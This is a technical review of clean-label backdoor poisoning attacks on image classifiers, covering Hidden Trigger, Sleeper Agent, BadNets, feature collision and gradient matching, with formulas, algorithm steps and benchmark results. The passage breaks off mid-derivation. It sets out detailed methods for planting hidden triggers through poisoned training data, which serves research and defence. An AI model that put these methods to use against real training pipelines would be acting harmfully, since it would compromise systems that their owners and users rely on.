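# Hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent poisoning attacks on image classifiers, and their restriction to one source class

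## Backdoors, clean labels and the classes an attack covers

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor sorts ordinary pictures correctly, but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when a picture contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Attackers often plant backdoors by data poisoning: they leave the classifier itself alone and alter some of the images from which it learns. Two methods of this sort are unusually hard to notice. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) described one in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, and Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) the other in *Sleeper Agent*. In both, every altered image keeps its correct label and none of them contains the trigger, which the attacker reveals only once the finished classifier is in use. ("Sleeper agent" is also a name for language models trained to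 switch behaviour on a cue, which is a different subject.)

The Hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent teams each built and tested their method for one pair of classes at a time, so that, for example, the classifier labels pictures of dogs as "cat" when they carry the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), who introduced a rival attack in *NARCISSUS*, wrote that the two methods can only support such one-to-one attacks. It is unclear whether the methods themselves have this limit or researchers have just usually tested them this way.

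### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Many of these experiments use the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, θ. Given images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the training algorithm looks for parameters that make the sum of the losses L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where f_θ is the network and the loss L is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. The algorithm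 repeatedly takes a few images, computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

An image's features are the numbers that the classifier's intermediate layers output. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones combine these into more complex shapes. The last layer divides the space of features into regions, one for each class. The classifier will therefore usually assign two images to the same class if their features are close together, however different they look to a person.

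A developer can train a whole network from random parameters, which is called training from scratch. It takes less computation to download a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and adjust it to the new task. In this fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning, the developer may retrain only the last layer or two and freeze the rest. If the victim freezes the features of a public network, an attacker can download the same network and compute in advance what features the victim's model will assign to any picture. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has to prepare the poisons before those features exist, and the poisons will help shape them.

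### BadNets and the stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who trained a network to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to stop signs in the training images and changed the labels to "speed limit". The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered images. A small picture of a flower or a bomb worked as well as the square. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

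This works because only the yellow square distinguishes the poisoned stop signs from the many ordinary, correctly labelled ones in the training set. Training can therefore reduce the loss on the poisons only by making the network respond to the square.

Gu and colleagues tried the same thing on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and testing all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digits. The networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Their error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so an owner checking accuracy on held-out pictures would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

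### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. *BadNets* assumes a very strong attacker, a dishonest contractor who trains the network for the victim and can change the data, the training procedure or the parameters. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), another team showed in the same year as *BadNets* that the attack also works without access to the training, and with far fewer poisons. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by the stage at which the attacker steps in, whether at the training data, the parameters of a finished model, or the inputs to a model in use.

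Hidden-trigger attacks are a form of data poisoning. The attacker puts altered pictures, called poisons, where the victim is likely to collect them, such as on the open web. Each pixel value in a poison may differ from the original by at most a small bound ε, usually 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the picture looks nearly unchanged. The victim trains a model on a collection that includes the poisons, and the attacker has no control over the training. Later the attacker adds the trigger, a small coloured patch, to a picture that the deployed model will classify. The patch doesn't have to stay within ε, but the attacker needs access to the model's inputs to add it. The attack succeeds if the model gives triggered pictures the wrong label that the attacker chose and still classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

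The two threat models otherwise differ. Saha and colleagues assume a victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network, and in their experiments the attacker has the same network. The pretrained network is clean, and only the fine-tuning images are poisoned. Souri and colleagues assume a victim who trains from scratch, using an architecture and procedure unknown to the attacker, who has to prepare the poisons on a surrogate model. Both attackers need pictures of at least two classes, because both compute their poisons from triggered pictures of the class they want misclassified. Zeng and colleagues object that attackers often lack such pictures. Somebody who contributes their own photographs to a face-recognition data set may have no pictures of the other people in it and may not know who they are.

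### Correct labels, and why a pasted patch fails

The *BadNets* recipe is a dirty-label attack because its poisons carry false labels. In a clean-label attack, every poison keeps a label that a person would accept. Souri and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice because an attacker who only puts pictures online may have no control over how the victim labels them.

The other reason is that false labels can give the attack away. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, put 100 mislabelled poisons into a training set of 50,000 images and then tried to find them with a crude filter. They trained a small classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, computed its loss on every image in the poisoned set, and inspected the images with the highest loss by eye. The top 300 contained about 20 poisons, whereas 300 images picked at random would contain fewer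 than one on average. That is only a fifth of the poisons, but a victim who finds 20 images with the same wrong label and the same black-and-white mark in the corner has enough to recognise the attack. The mark is a weakness even when the labels are correct. Saha and colleagues note that a visible trigger in the training data lets the victim spot the poisons by inspection and reveals the trigger before the attacker has used it.

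An obvious remedy is to paste the patch only on pictures that already belong to the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to predict. For example, an attacker who wants the model to predict "cat" would put the patch on pictures of cats and leave their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues tried this, and it mostly failed. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class.

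Their explanation is that the natural features of the picture already account for the label, so training does little to tie the label to the patch. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, a training image pushes up the score of that class in proportion to 1 − p. If the network is already fairly good, a cat with a patch, labelled "cat", may have p = 0.99 because of its ears and whiskers, which makes 1 − p equal to 0.01. A dog with the same patch and the false label "cat" may have p = 0.01, which makes 1 − p equal to 0.99. The push from the mislabelled picture is about a hundred times as large, and the patch is the only feature that distinguishes the mislabelled dogs from the correctly labelled ones.

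Zeng and colleagues compared false-label and correct-label versions of two attacks on CIFAR-10, with "bird" as the target class and only 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of triggered test images from the other nine classes that the model classifies as the target class. The *BadNets* patch reached 88.12% with false labels and 2.60% with correct ones. The second trigger, a pattern blended faintly into the whole picture, reached 77.99% and 1.40%. False labels do not guarantee success, though, since both attacks stayed below 0.5% even with false labels on the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, with 50 poisons among 100,000 images.

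Poisoning many more images can make up for the lack of false labels. In another CIFAR-10 test, Zeng and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images within the target class, birds, for three clean-label attacks: the patch, the blended pattern, and the method that Turner's team had designed as an improvement, which makes each picture harder to classify before pasting the trigger on it. All three passed 90% success once about 70% of the target class was poisoned, or some 3,500 pictures instead of 25. By then the model's accuracy on clean pictures of the target class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, a difference that a victim would notice by comparing accuracy class by class. The network had probably come to rely on the trigger to recognise birds and had learnt less from the birds themselves.

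The 70% figure comes from one data set and one training recipe, and may not hold for others. Zeng's team trained with random crops and flips, which can cut off or move a trigger in a corner. Turner's team began without them and later repeated the pattern in all four corners so that it would survive them. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same competition between the trigger and the natural features of the target class, but overcomes it with a fixed pattern that needs no optimisation. Adding a faint pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, with changes of at most 10 on the 255 scale, to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images gave a success rate of up to 95.72%. The failure is therefore specific to pasting an arbitrary small patch on a modest number of correctly labelled pictures, which was the obvious approach in 2019. The hidden-trigger methods got round this by keeping the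 patch out of the training set and altering the target-class pictures so that training on them has an effect like that of training on patched pictures from another class.

Defenders have studied clean-label attacks less than dirty-label ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the great majority reported tests only against dirty-label attacks.

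### Which classes an attack covers

A trigger needs a rule for which wrong class it should produce. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) write this rule as a function φ, so that a triggered image whose true class is y should be classified as φ(y).

In a one-to-one attack, the attacker picks one source class and one target class, so that the model classifies triggered dogs as cats, for example. In an all-to-one attack, φ(y) is the same for every y, so the model classifies triggered images from every class as cats. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, usually the next class on the list, φ(y) = (y + 1) mod K for K classes. The model then classifies triggered airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds and, at the end of the list, trucks as airplanes. *BadNets* already included both one-to-one and all-to-all attacks.

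Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, study attacks that range between all-to-one and all-to-all. An all-to-X attack divides the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target, with a single trigger for all of them. For instance, triggered cats and dogs might be classified as trucks, and triggered ships and airplanes as frogs. The attack is all-to-one when X = 1 and all-to-all when X = K, the number of classes.

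More targets make the attack harder. When Wang's team poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 in the *BadNets* manner, the success rate was 87.8% for one target class, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. With 5% poisoned, the gap was much smaller, at 97.4% for one target and 86.7% for ten. In an all-to-one attack the target depends only on the trigger, whereas with several targets the network must also recognise the image's original class. Wang's team raised success on CIFAR-10 by 6.7% on average by giving similar classes a common target and choosing targets far from them in feature space. For the one-to-one question, these results suggest that a backdoor covering every class is not inherently harder to learn than one that treats classes differently, at least when the poisons have false labels and a visible trigger.

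Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. The attacker chooses one test image, such as a photograph of a dog, and alters training pictures of cats so that the trained model classifies the unaltered photograph as a cat. Souri and colleagues observe that such attacks often fail when they target more than one image. Hidden-trigger methods grew out of this work, but they had to work on any picture from a whole class instead of one known photograph.

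### Poisoned, triggered and predicted

The attacker makes three choices: the class of the pictures to poison, the class of the pictures that will carry the trigger when the model is in use, and the class the model should then predict. The first two are the same in the stop-sign attack, which may be why people so often treat them as one, but they differ in clean-label attacks.

| Attack | Poisons come from | Trigger goes on | Model should predict |
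|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign attack of Gu and colleagues | stop signs, with false labels | stop signs | speed limit |
| Patch pasted on correctly labelled cats | cats | any class except cats | cat |
| Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, for dogs and cats | cats | dogs | cat |
| Poisoning aimed at one test image | cats | nothing; the aim is one dog photograph | cat |

In the hidden-trigger attacks, the poisoned pictures come from the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict. To have patched dogs classified as cats, the attacker alters only cat pictures in the training set and uses patched dogs only to compute those alterations. Souri and colleagues note that their method does not require all the poisons to come from the target class; they chose this to follow the set-up of Saha and colleagues. When Zeng's team wrote that the two methods are restricted to one-to-one attacks,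 they were referring to the classes of the pictures that carry the trigger, not those of the poisoned pictures.

Terms vary between papers, which makes the literature hard to follow. Saha and colleagues call the triggered class the source and the predicted class the target, though the caption of their overview figure mistakenly describes the poisons as looking like the source. When Goldblum and colleagues discuss poisoning aimed at a single image, they call that image the "target" and use "base" for the class that supplies the poisons and that the model should predict. In writing on transfer learning, a "source task" is whatever the network learnt first and is unrelated to triggers. Gu and colleagues use "single target attack" for an attack that makes the model classify images from one class as another, while Wang and colleagues use "single-target" for attacks that make it classify images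 from every class as the same one.

"Source-specific", a common synonym for one-to-one, is the most ambiguous of these terms. *BadPatches* (2025) defines it by the class from which the attacker draws the poisons. That fits the stop-sign example, but it would make cats the source class in a hidden-trigger attack on dogs. Abad and colleagues define it by effect: the trigger works only on pictures of one class. (They write "source-agnostic" but plainly mean the opposite.) This definition is stricter than the one-to-one rule. An attacker who wants triggered dogs classified as cats may not care how the model classifies a triggered horse. Under the stricter definition, the attack is source-specific only if the model still classifies that horse correctly.

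## The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack: matching features

The Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack extends an earlier poisoning method called feature collision, which gives one picture the features of another. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used feature collision to target a single test photograph. Saha and colleagues adapted it to pictures that carry a trigger.

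### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a dog, u, as a fish. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a fish, t, and searches for a poison z that still looks like t to a person but has almost the same features as u. If f(z) stands for the features of z in the layer before the last, Shafahi and colleagues look for the z that minimises

‖f(z) − f(u)‖² + β‖z − t‖²

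The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the dog's. The second is the squared distance between the poison's pixels and the fish's, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to appearance. The search alternates between changing the pixels to move the features towards the dog's and moving the pixels part of the way back towards the original fish. Both distances can become small because the features depend on the pixels through many non-linear layers, so the right combination of tiny changes to thousands of pixels can move the features a long way.

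A person who sees z will label it "fish". If the victim then retrains only the last layer on data that includes z, training moves the boundary between the classes until z, whose features lie among those of the dogs, is on the fish side. The photograph u has nearly the same features as z, so it ends up on the fish side too, even though the victim never trained on it.

Shafahi's team tried this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained its last layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test pictures, using one poison per attack, and succeeded every time. An earlier method had managed 57% on the same task. The poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, yet accuracy on the other test pictures fell by only about 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They point out that the attack always worked partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only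 1,801 training pictures to fit, so it could classify all of them correctly, including the poison.

### From one photograph to a class

Saha and colleagues make the poison collide with a picture that carries the trigger. To paste the trigger on a source-class picture s, they compute

s̃ = s ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Here p holds the trigger's pixels, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patched picture s̃ therefore has the trigger's pixels where m is 1 and the original pixels elsewhere. Changing which positions in m equal 1 moves the patch.

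Given a target-class picture t, the attacker then looks for the poison z that minimises

‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of the same pixel of t

The fixed limit ε takes the place of the penalty β. The trigger appears only in s̃, which the attacker never publishes.

One such poison would make a poor backdoor. Saha and colleagues expected it to work only on the same source picture with the patch in the same place, whereas they wanted any picture of the class to work with the patch anywhere. Their algorithm therefore makes K poisons together, with K = 100 in the ImageNet experiments:

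1. Take K random pictures of the target class. Each is the starting point for one poison.
2. Draw K random pictures of the source class and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Compute the features of the poisons and of the patched pictures. Go through the poisons one by one and pair each with the nearest patched picture that is still free.
4. Change the pixels of all the poisons by one gradient step that reduces the sum of the squared feature distances within the pairs.
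5. Wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. (Steps 4 and 5 together make up projected gradient descent.)
6. Return to step 2 with fresh source pictures and fresh patch positions, and stop when the distances are small.

The ImageNet runs took 5,000 rounds, or about five minutes for 100 poisons on one graphics card. Because the patched pictures change in every round, each poison moves towards the region where patched source pictures generally lie, rather than towards any one picture. Pairing each poison with a different patched picture keeps the poisons spread over that region. Without this restriction, they might all move towards the same few pictures. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing exactly, but the greedy version in step 3 is faster.

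Saha's team call step 3 a one-to-one assignment, which is easy to confuse with a one-to-one attack. The assignment pairs individual pictures regardless of class. The source class enters the algorithm only in step 2, when the attacker chooses which pictures to draw, and the team also tried drawing them from many classes, with less success. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) is ambiguous about whether the attack works only on source-class images. It says that any image with the trigger activates the backdoor, but also that most feature-collision attacks can move only source-class images to the target class.

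### An example with two features

To illustrate the effect on the last layer with invented numbers, suppose a network has only two features: x, which separates dogs from cats, and y, which responds to the patch. Ordinary dogs lie at (−2, 0), dogs with the patch at (−2, 2) and cats at (2, 0). The last layer computes a score and classifies the image as a cat if the score is positive. Before the attack, the score equals x, so dogs with the patch are still classified as dogs.

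The attacker now alters some cat pictures until their features are close to (−2, 2). They still look like cats and carry the label "cat", but the network gives them a score of −2, or a probability of about 0.12 for "cat". As with the falsely labelled pictures earlier, each picture pushes on the weights with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives its label. This strength is about 0.88 for a poisoned picture and 0.12 for an ordinary picture of a dog or cat.

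In a linear last layer, each picture changes the weights in proportion to this push multiplied by its features, with the sign reversed for dogs. With one poison for every eight cats and eight dogs, the proportion in the ImageNet experiments, the poison changes the weights of x and y by 0.88 × (−2, 2), or about (−1.8, +1.8). Each of the 16 ordinary pictures adds 0.24 to the weight of x, about 3.8 in all, and nothing to the weight of y. The weight of x therefore still rises, and the weight of y rises from zero. After many such steps, the score might be x + 1.5y.

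| Pictures | Features | Score before, x | Score after, x + 1.5y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dogs | (−2, 0) | −2, dog | −2, dog |
| Ordinary cats | (2, 0) | 2, cat | 2, cat |
| Poisons, labelled "cat" | (−2, 2) | −2, dog | 1, cat |
| Dogs with the patch | (−2, 2) | −2, dog | 1, cat |

Ordinary pictures keep the same scores because their y is zero. A real network has thousands of features, and the patched pictures form a loose cloud. Saha and colleagues plotted one pair of ImageNet classes in two dimensions before and after the attack, and only some of the patched pictures crossed the boundary.

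### Experiments with two classes

For their main experiments, Saha and colleagues took AlexNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and froze everything except its last layer. They retrained that layer from random weights to tell two ImageNet classes apart, and repeated this for ten random pairs, such as coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds or unicycles and partridges. From each class, they used 200 pictures to make poisons, 800 for training and 100 for testing, with no overlap. The triggers were random grids of 4 × 4 colours, smoothly enlarged to 30 × 30 pixels, which is less than 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. For each pair, they made 400 poisons, selected the 100 with the smallest feature distances, and added these to the 800 target-class training pictures. They tested the attack by pasting the trigger on each of the 100 source-class test pictures in ten random positions.

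A network trained on clean data classified 98.7% of these patched pictures correctly, so the patch alone had almost no effect. After poisoning, that figure fell to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.3% to 98.2%. With only two classes, every mistake on a source-class picture is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate on the source class was 56.3%. The effect is clear, but a patched coffeepot was only slightly more likely to be classified as a deerhound than as a coffeepot. Results varied between pairs, with a spread of about 15 points.

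The attack looked stronger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on patched source-class pictures dropped from 99.3% to 18.2%. But the conditions were also easier for the attacker, with 800 poisons for 1,500 target-class pictures and an 8 × 8 patch that covered 6% of each picture and always sat in the same corner.

Patch size mattered a lot on ImageNet too. With 100 poisons, accuracy on patched pictures was 63.0% with a patch of 15 × 15 pixels and 11.8% with one of 60 × 60. Part of this difference may not come from the poisoning, because a large patch can hide the object. Raising the pixel limit ε from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy only from 46.0% to 42.2%, so the attacker gained little from making the changes more visible.

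The choice of classes made almost no difference on average. Random pairs gave 43.7%, ten hand-picked pairs of dissimilar classes (such as school bus and bullet train, or warplane and French bulldog) gave 42.8%, and ten pairs of dog breeds gave 41.9%. The result for random pairs contradicts a later claim by Souri and colleagues that the method is only effective on hand-selected pairs, at least for classifiers with two classes.

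Saha's team also ran the *BadNets* attack in the same setting. The table shows accuracy on patched source-class images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Poisons added to 800 target-class pictures | Hidden Trigger | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The two attacks perform about equally well. When the victim freezes everything but the last layer, that layer receives only features and labels. If a cat picture has exactly the same features as a picture of a patched dog, training on it with the correct label "cat" is the same as training on the patched dog with the false label "cat". The two attacks would then be identical, and the small gaps in the table suggest that the real feature matches came close to this. Hiding the trigger therefore weakens the attack very little, as long as the features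 stay frozen and the attacker knows them.

These experiments cannot show how many classes the backdoor covers, because a two-class network has only one possible source class for each target. Saha and colleagues also trained classifiers with 20 and 1,000 classes, and those results provide direct evidence on this question.

### When the features change

Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more of the network. To test this, they made the poisons collide in an earlier layer, the last of AlexNet's convolutional layers. Accuracy on patched source-class pictures was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer. It rose to 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three layers from random weights, with accuracy on clean pictures still above 98%. The layers that produced the colliding features were still frozen, so a perfect collision would have survived.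 But the collisions were only approximate, and three trainable layers have more ways than a single layer to separate pictures whose features are close but not equal.

Retraining every layer causes a more basic problem, which Shafahi and colleagues had already found with single photographs. They trained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, added one poisoned frog designed to match the features of a certain airplane, and continued training with all layers free to change. The early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed among those of the other airplanes. The boundary in the last layer barely moved. They argue that the poison exploits flaws in how the early layers compute features, and that training on it with the label "frog" corrects those flaws.

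They solved this by using 50 poisons made from different pictures and blending the chosen test picture into each at 30% opacity. This worked in about 60% of trials that aimed to have a bird classified as a dog. The Hidden Trigger attack cannot do the same, because blending a patched dog into every poison would put the trigger back into the training data. Blending at 30% can also change a pixel by up to 76 out of 255, far above the limit of 16.

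A victim who trains from scratch does not even start from the attacker's features. The poisons match the features of patched dogs in the attacker's network because the attacker tuned their pixels to that network's flaws. A network trained from different random weights will develop different flaws, and in it a cat with faint noise will probably have the features of a cat. Training on that image then has little effect, for the same reason as training on correctly labelled cats with the patch pasted on, and nothing in the training set connects patched dogs with cats.

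### The Schwarzschild benchmark

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) measured how much the results of several poisoning attacks depend on such conditions. They first reproduced the original CIFAR-10 test of the Hidden Trigger attack as closely as they could, then changed one thing at a time. Each success rate comes from 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and pictures. A trial succeeds if the network assigns one patched source-class picture to the target class.

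| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original: AlexNet variant, 800 poisons, 8 × 8 patch | 69% |
| Patch of 5 × 5 pixels | 33% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100 | 25% |
| Patch of 3 × 3 pixels | 20% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, instead of AlexNet | 18% |
| Random crops and flips during pretraining | 11% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

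The row on pretraining concerns a weakness in the original experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the pretraining and fine-tuning data overlapped, so the network had already learnt to recognise the classes under attack. People usually fine-tune a network to do something new. They also routinely use crops and flips, so an ordinary victim's training would probably combine several of the conditions that are less favourable to the attack.

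A later standard test used a pixel-change limit of 8 and a 5 × 5 patch. For transfer learning, the victim takes a frozen network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisons. The Hidden Trigger attack succeeded in 10% of trials when the attacker knew the network and 9.5% when the victim used a different one. When the victim instead trained a network from scratch on all 50,000 pictures, including 500 poisons, the attack succeeded in 2.67% of trials. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the success rates were 3% with a known network, 0.5% with a different one, and 0% with training from scratch.

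Some of these figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives 2% and 4% for the two CIFAR-10 transfer-learning tests, and 0%, 4% and 1% for the three networks trained from scratch, an average of 1.7% for those three. The attack fails whichever figures are used. The standard test is harsher than the original experiments, with half the pixel limit and a smaller patch. That does not explain the failure on networks trained from scratch, since Souri and colleagues found similarly low rates with a limit of 16.

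The low rate in transfer learning needs a different explanation, because the attacker knew the features and the victim kept them frozen. Adding poisons did not help. With 250 poisons, equal to the number of target-class pictures in that training set, the Hidden Trigger attack still succeeded in only 10% of trials. The original feature collision attack, aimed at one known photograph, reached 93% with the same number of poisons on the same network. The collisions themselves therefore seem to have worked, and the difficulty was probably in generalizing from the patched pictures used to make the poisons to new ones. A small patch makes this harder because it changes a picture's features less.

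Schwarzschild's team also considered how many poisons an attacker could realistically plant. They searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. Depending on the class, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14. The main ImageNet experiment of Saha and colleagues used 100 poisons alongside 800 clean pictures, so poisons made up about 11% of the class. To reach that share through one website, an attacker would need to be among the largest suppliers of pictures of that class.

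### Later uses of feature collision

Researchers have since found better ways to exploit features that they know. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a defence using the same benchmark's settings and reported the attacks' success rates without it. Feature collision against one photograph, with a ResNet-18 known to the attacker, succeeded in 15%, 25% and 35% of trials as the pixel limit rose from 8 to 16 and 22. Another attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 95% to 100%. It surrounds the chosen photograph with poisons in feature space so that the photograph lies near their centre, whereas feature collision places every poison on top of it. Each rate rests on 20 trials, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The 500 poisons made up only 1% of the training set, compared with 10% in the earlier test, which may explain why feature collision did so much worse than the 93%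 reported there.

Feature collision with one source class is still used outside image classification. *DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that recognise spoken commands, speakers and emotions. The attack hides a trigger sound in recordings of the source class and alters correctly labelled recordings of the target class until the features of the two sets match. The new parts are a neural network that embeds the trigger differently in every recording and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses the alterations in place of the projected gradient steps. With 0.8% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate on three sets of spoken commands was between 88% and 90%.

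Success was lower for emotions, at 77% to 79%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more scattered features. In a further test on spoken commands, they made the poisons on one network and attacked another, and still reached 77% to 84%. The Hidden Trigger attack achieved only 2% on images when the victim used a different network, but the data, the trigger and the search method all differ, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap. Huang and colleagues describe the attack in the same terms as Saha and colleagues, with the attacker adding the trigger to recordings of the source class and the network assigning them to the target class.

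## Sleeper Agent: matching gradients

When the victim trains a network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to use for a feature collision. Sleeper Agent therefore uses the gradient, which determines the direction in which a training picture moves the network's parameters. Souri and colleagues alter pictures of cats so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on patched pictures of dogs falsely labeled "cat".

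### The two-level problem

Suppose the training set holds N pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The attacker may add a perturbation δᵢ to M of them, changing no pixel by more than ε. For the other pictures δᵢ is zero. D_s stands for the distribution of source-class pictures, y_t for the target class, and x + p for the picture x with the patch p pasted on it. The attacker wants the perturbations that minimise

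E over x from D_s of L(f_θ*(x + p), y_t)

where θ* is the value of θ that minimises Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The second line describes the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned data, which produces the parameters θ*. The first line is the trained network's average loss on patched source-class pictures, with the target class as their label. This loss is small when the network classifies patched dogs as cats. The attacker controls only the perturbations, which affect the loss only through θ*, the result of the whole training run.

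To solve this directly, the attacker would have to trace how a small change to one pixel of one cat picture carries through every step of training to the finished network. Souri and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 victim networks for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128 pictures, or about 31,000 steps. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the pictures.

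Researchers have solved the problem directly for simple models such as logistic regression. For deep networks, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues) approximated the solution by tracing the poisons' effect through only a few training steps and averaging over many networks. This worked on CIFAR-10, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reports that it took as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of normal training. *Witches' Brew* estimates that the same method would need more than 500 days on one graphics card to poison ImageNet, while its own method, gradient matching, needed less than four hours.

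### From one photograph to a patched class

*Witches' Brew* targets a single known photograph, as feature collision originally did, and has no trigger. If the attacker could add the target, say a photograph of a dog, to the training set with the label "cat", every training step on it would push the network towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter pictures of cats until their average gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled dog. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient lengths vary greatly during training.

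With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16, this attack succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. In the same framework, feature collision succeeded in 1.25% and MetaPoison in 42.5%. These averages come from only ten photographs, each tested on eight networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 such attacks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, aiming each of 100 airplane photographs at each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%. Nearly 59% of the attacks succeeded on every network tested, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Photographs that a clean network classified correctly throughout its training were the hardest to attack.

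Gradient matching also weakened quickly when Geiping's team targeted several photographs at once. With the budget fixed at 1% of the training set, the success rate per photograph fell from 90% for one to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 photographs and a budget of 4%, the success rate was 18%. Each photograph has its own gradient, and the same poisons must match all of them.

Sleeper Agent aims at far more pictures than this, since it has to work on any patched picture of the source class. It replaces the single photograph with an average over that class, which gives the adversarial loss

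L_adv(θ) = E over x from D_s of L(f_θ(x + p), y_t)

The attacker estimates its gradient, ∇L_adv, by averaging over patched source-class pictures from the training set. ∇L_train is the average gradient of the M poisons with their correct labels. The attacker then alters the poisons to minimise the alignment loss

A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A depends on the source class only through D_s, so an attacker could in principle average over patched pictures of every class instead.

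The patch probably makes it feasible to attack a whole class. Sixteen unpatched photographs have little in common beyond their class, which the network must still recognise. Patched photographs share a feature that clean training photographs lack, and the network can tie that feature to a new label without unlearning anything else. The gradients of the patched photographs should therefore have a large common part, which the poisons need to match.

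Feature collision can be seen as gradient matching restricted to the last layer, where two pictures with the same features and label have the same gradient. Sleeper Agent compares the gradients of all the layers, so it accounts for how training will change the features.

### Why an aligned step lowers the adversarial loss

Suppose the victim takes one training step with learning rate η. The gradient is the sum of a part g_c from the clean pictures and a part g_p from the poisons, so the parameters move from θ to

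θ′ = θ − η(g_c + g_p)

For a small step, the change in any smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement. Applied to the adversarial loss, this gives

L_adv(θ′) ≈ L_adv(θ) − η ∇L_adv · g_c − η ∇L_adv · g_p

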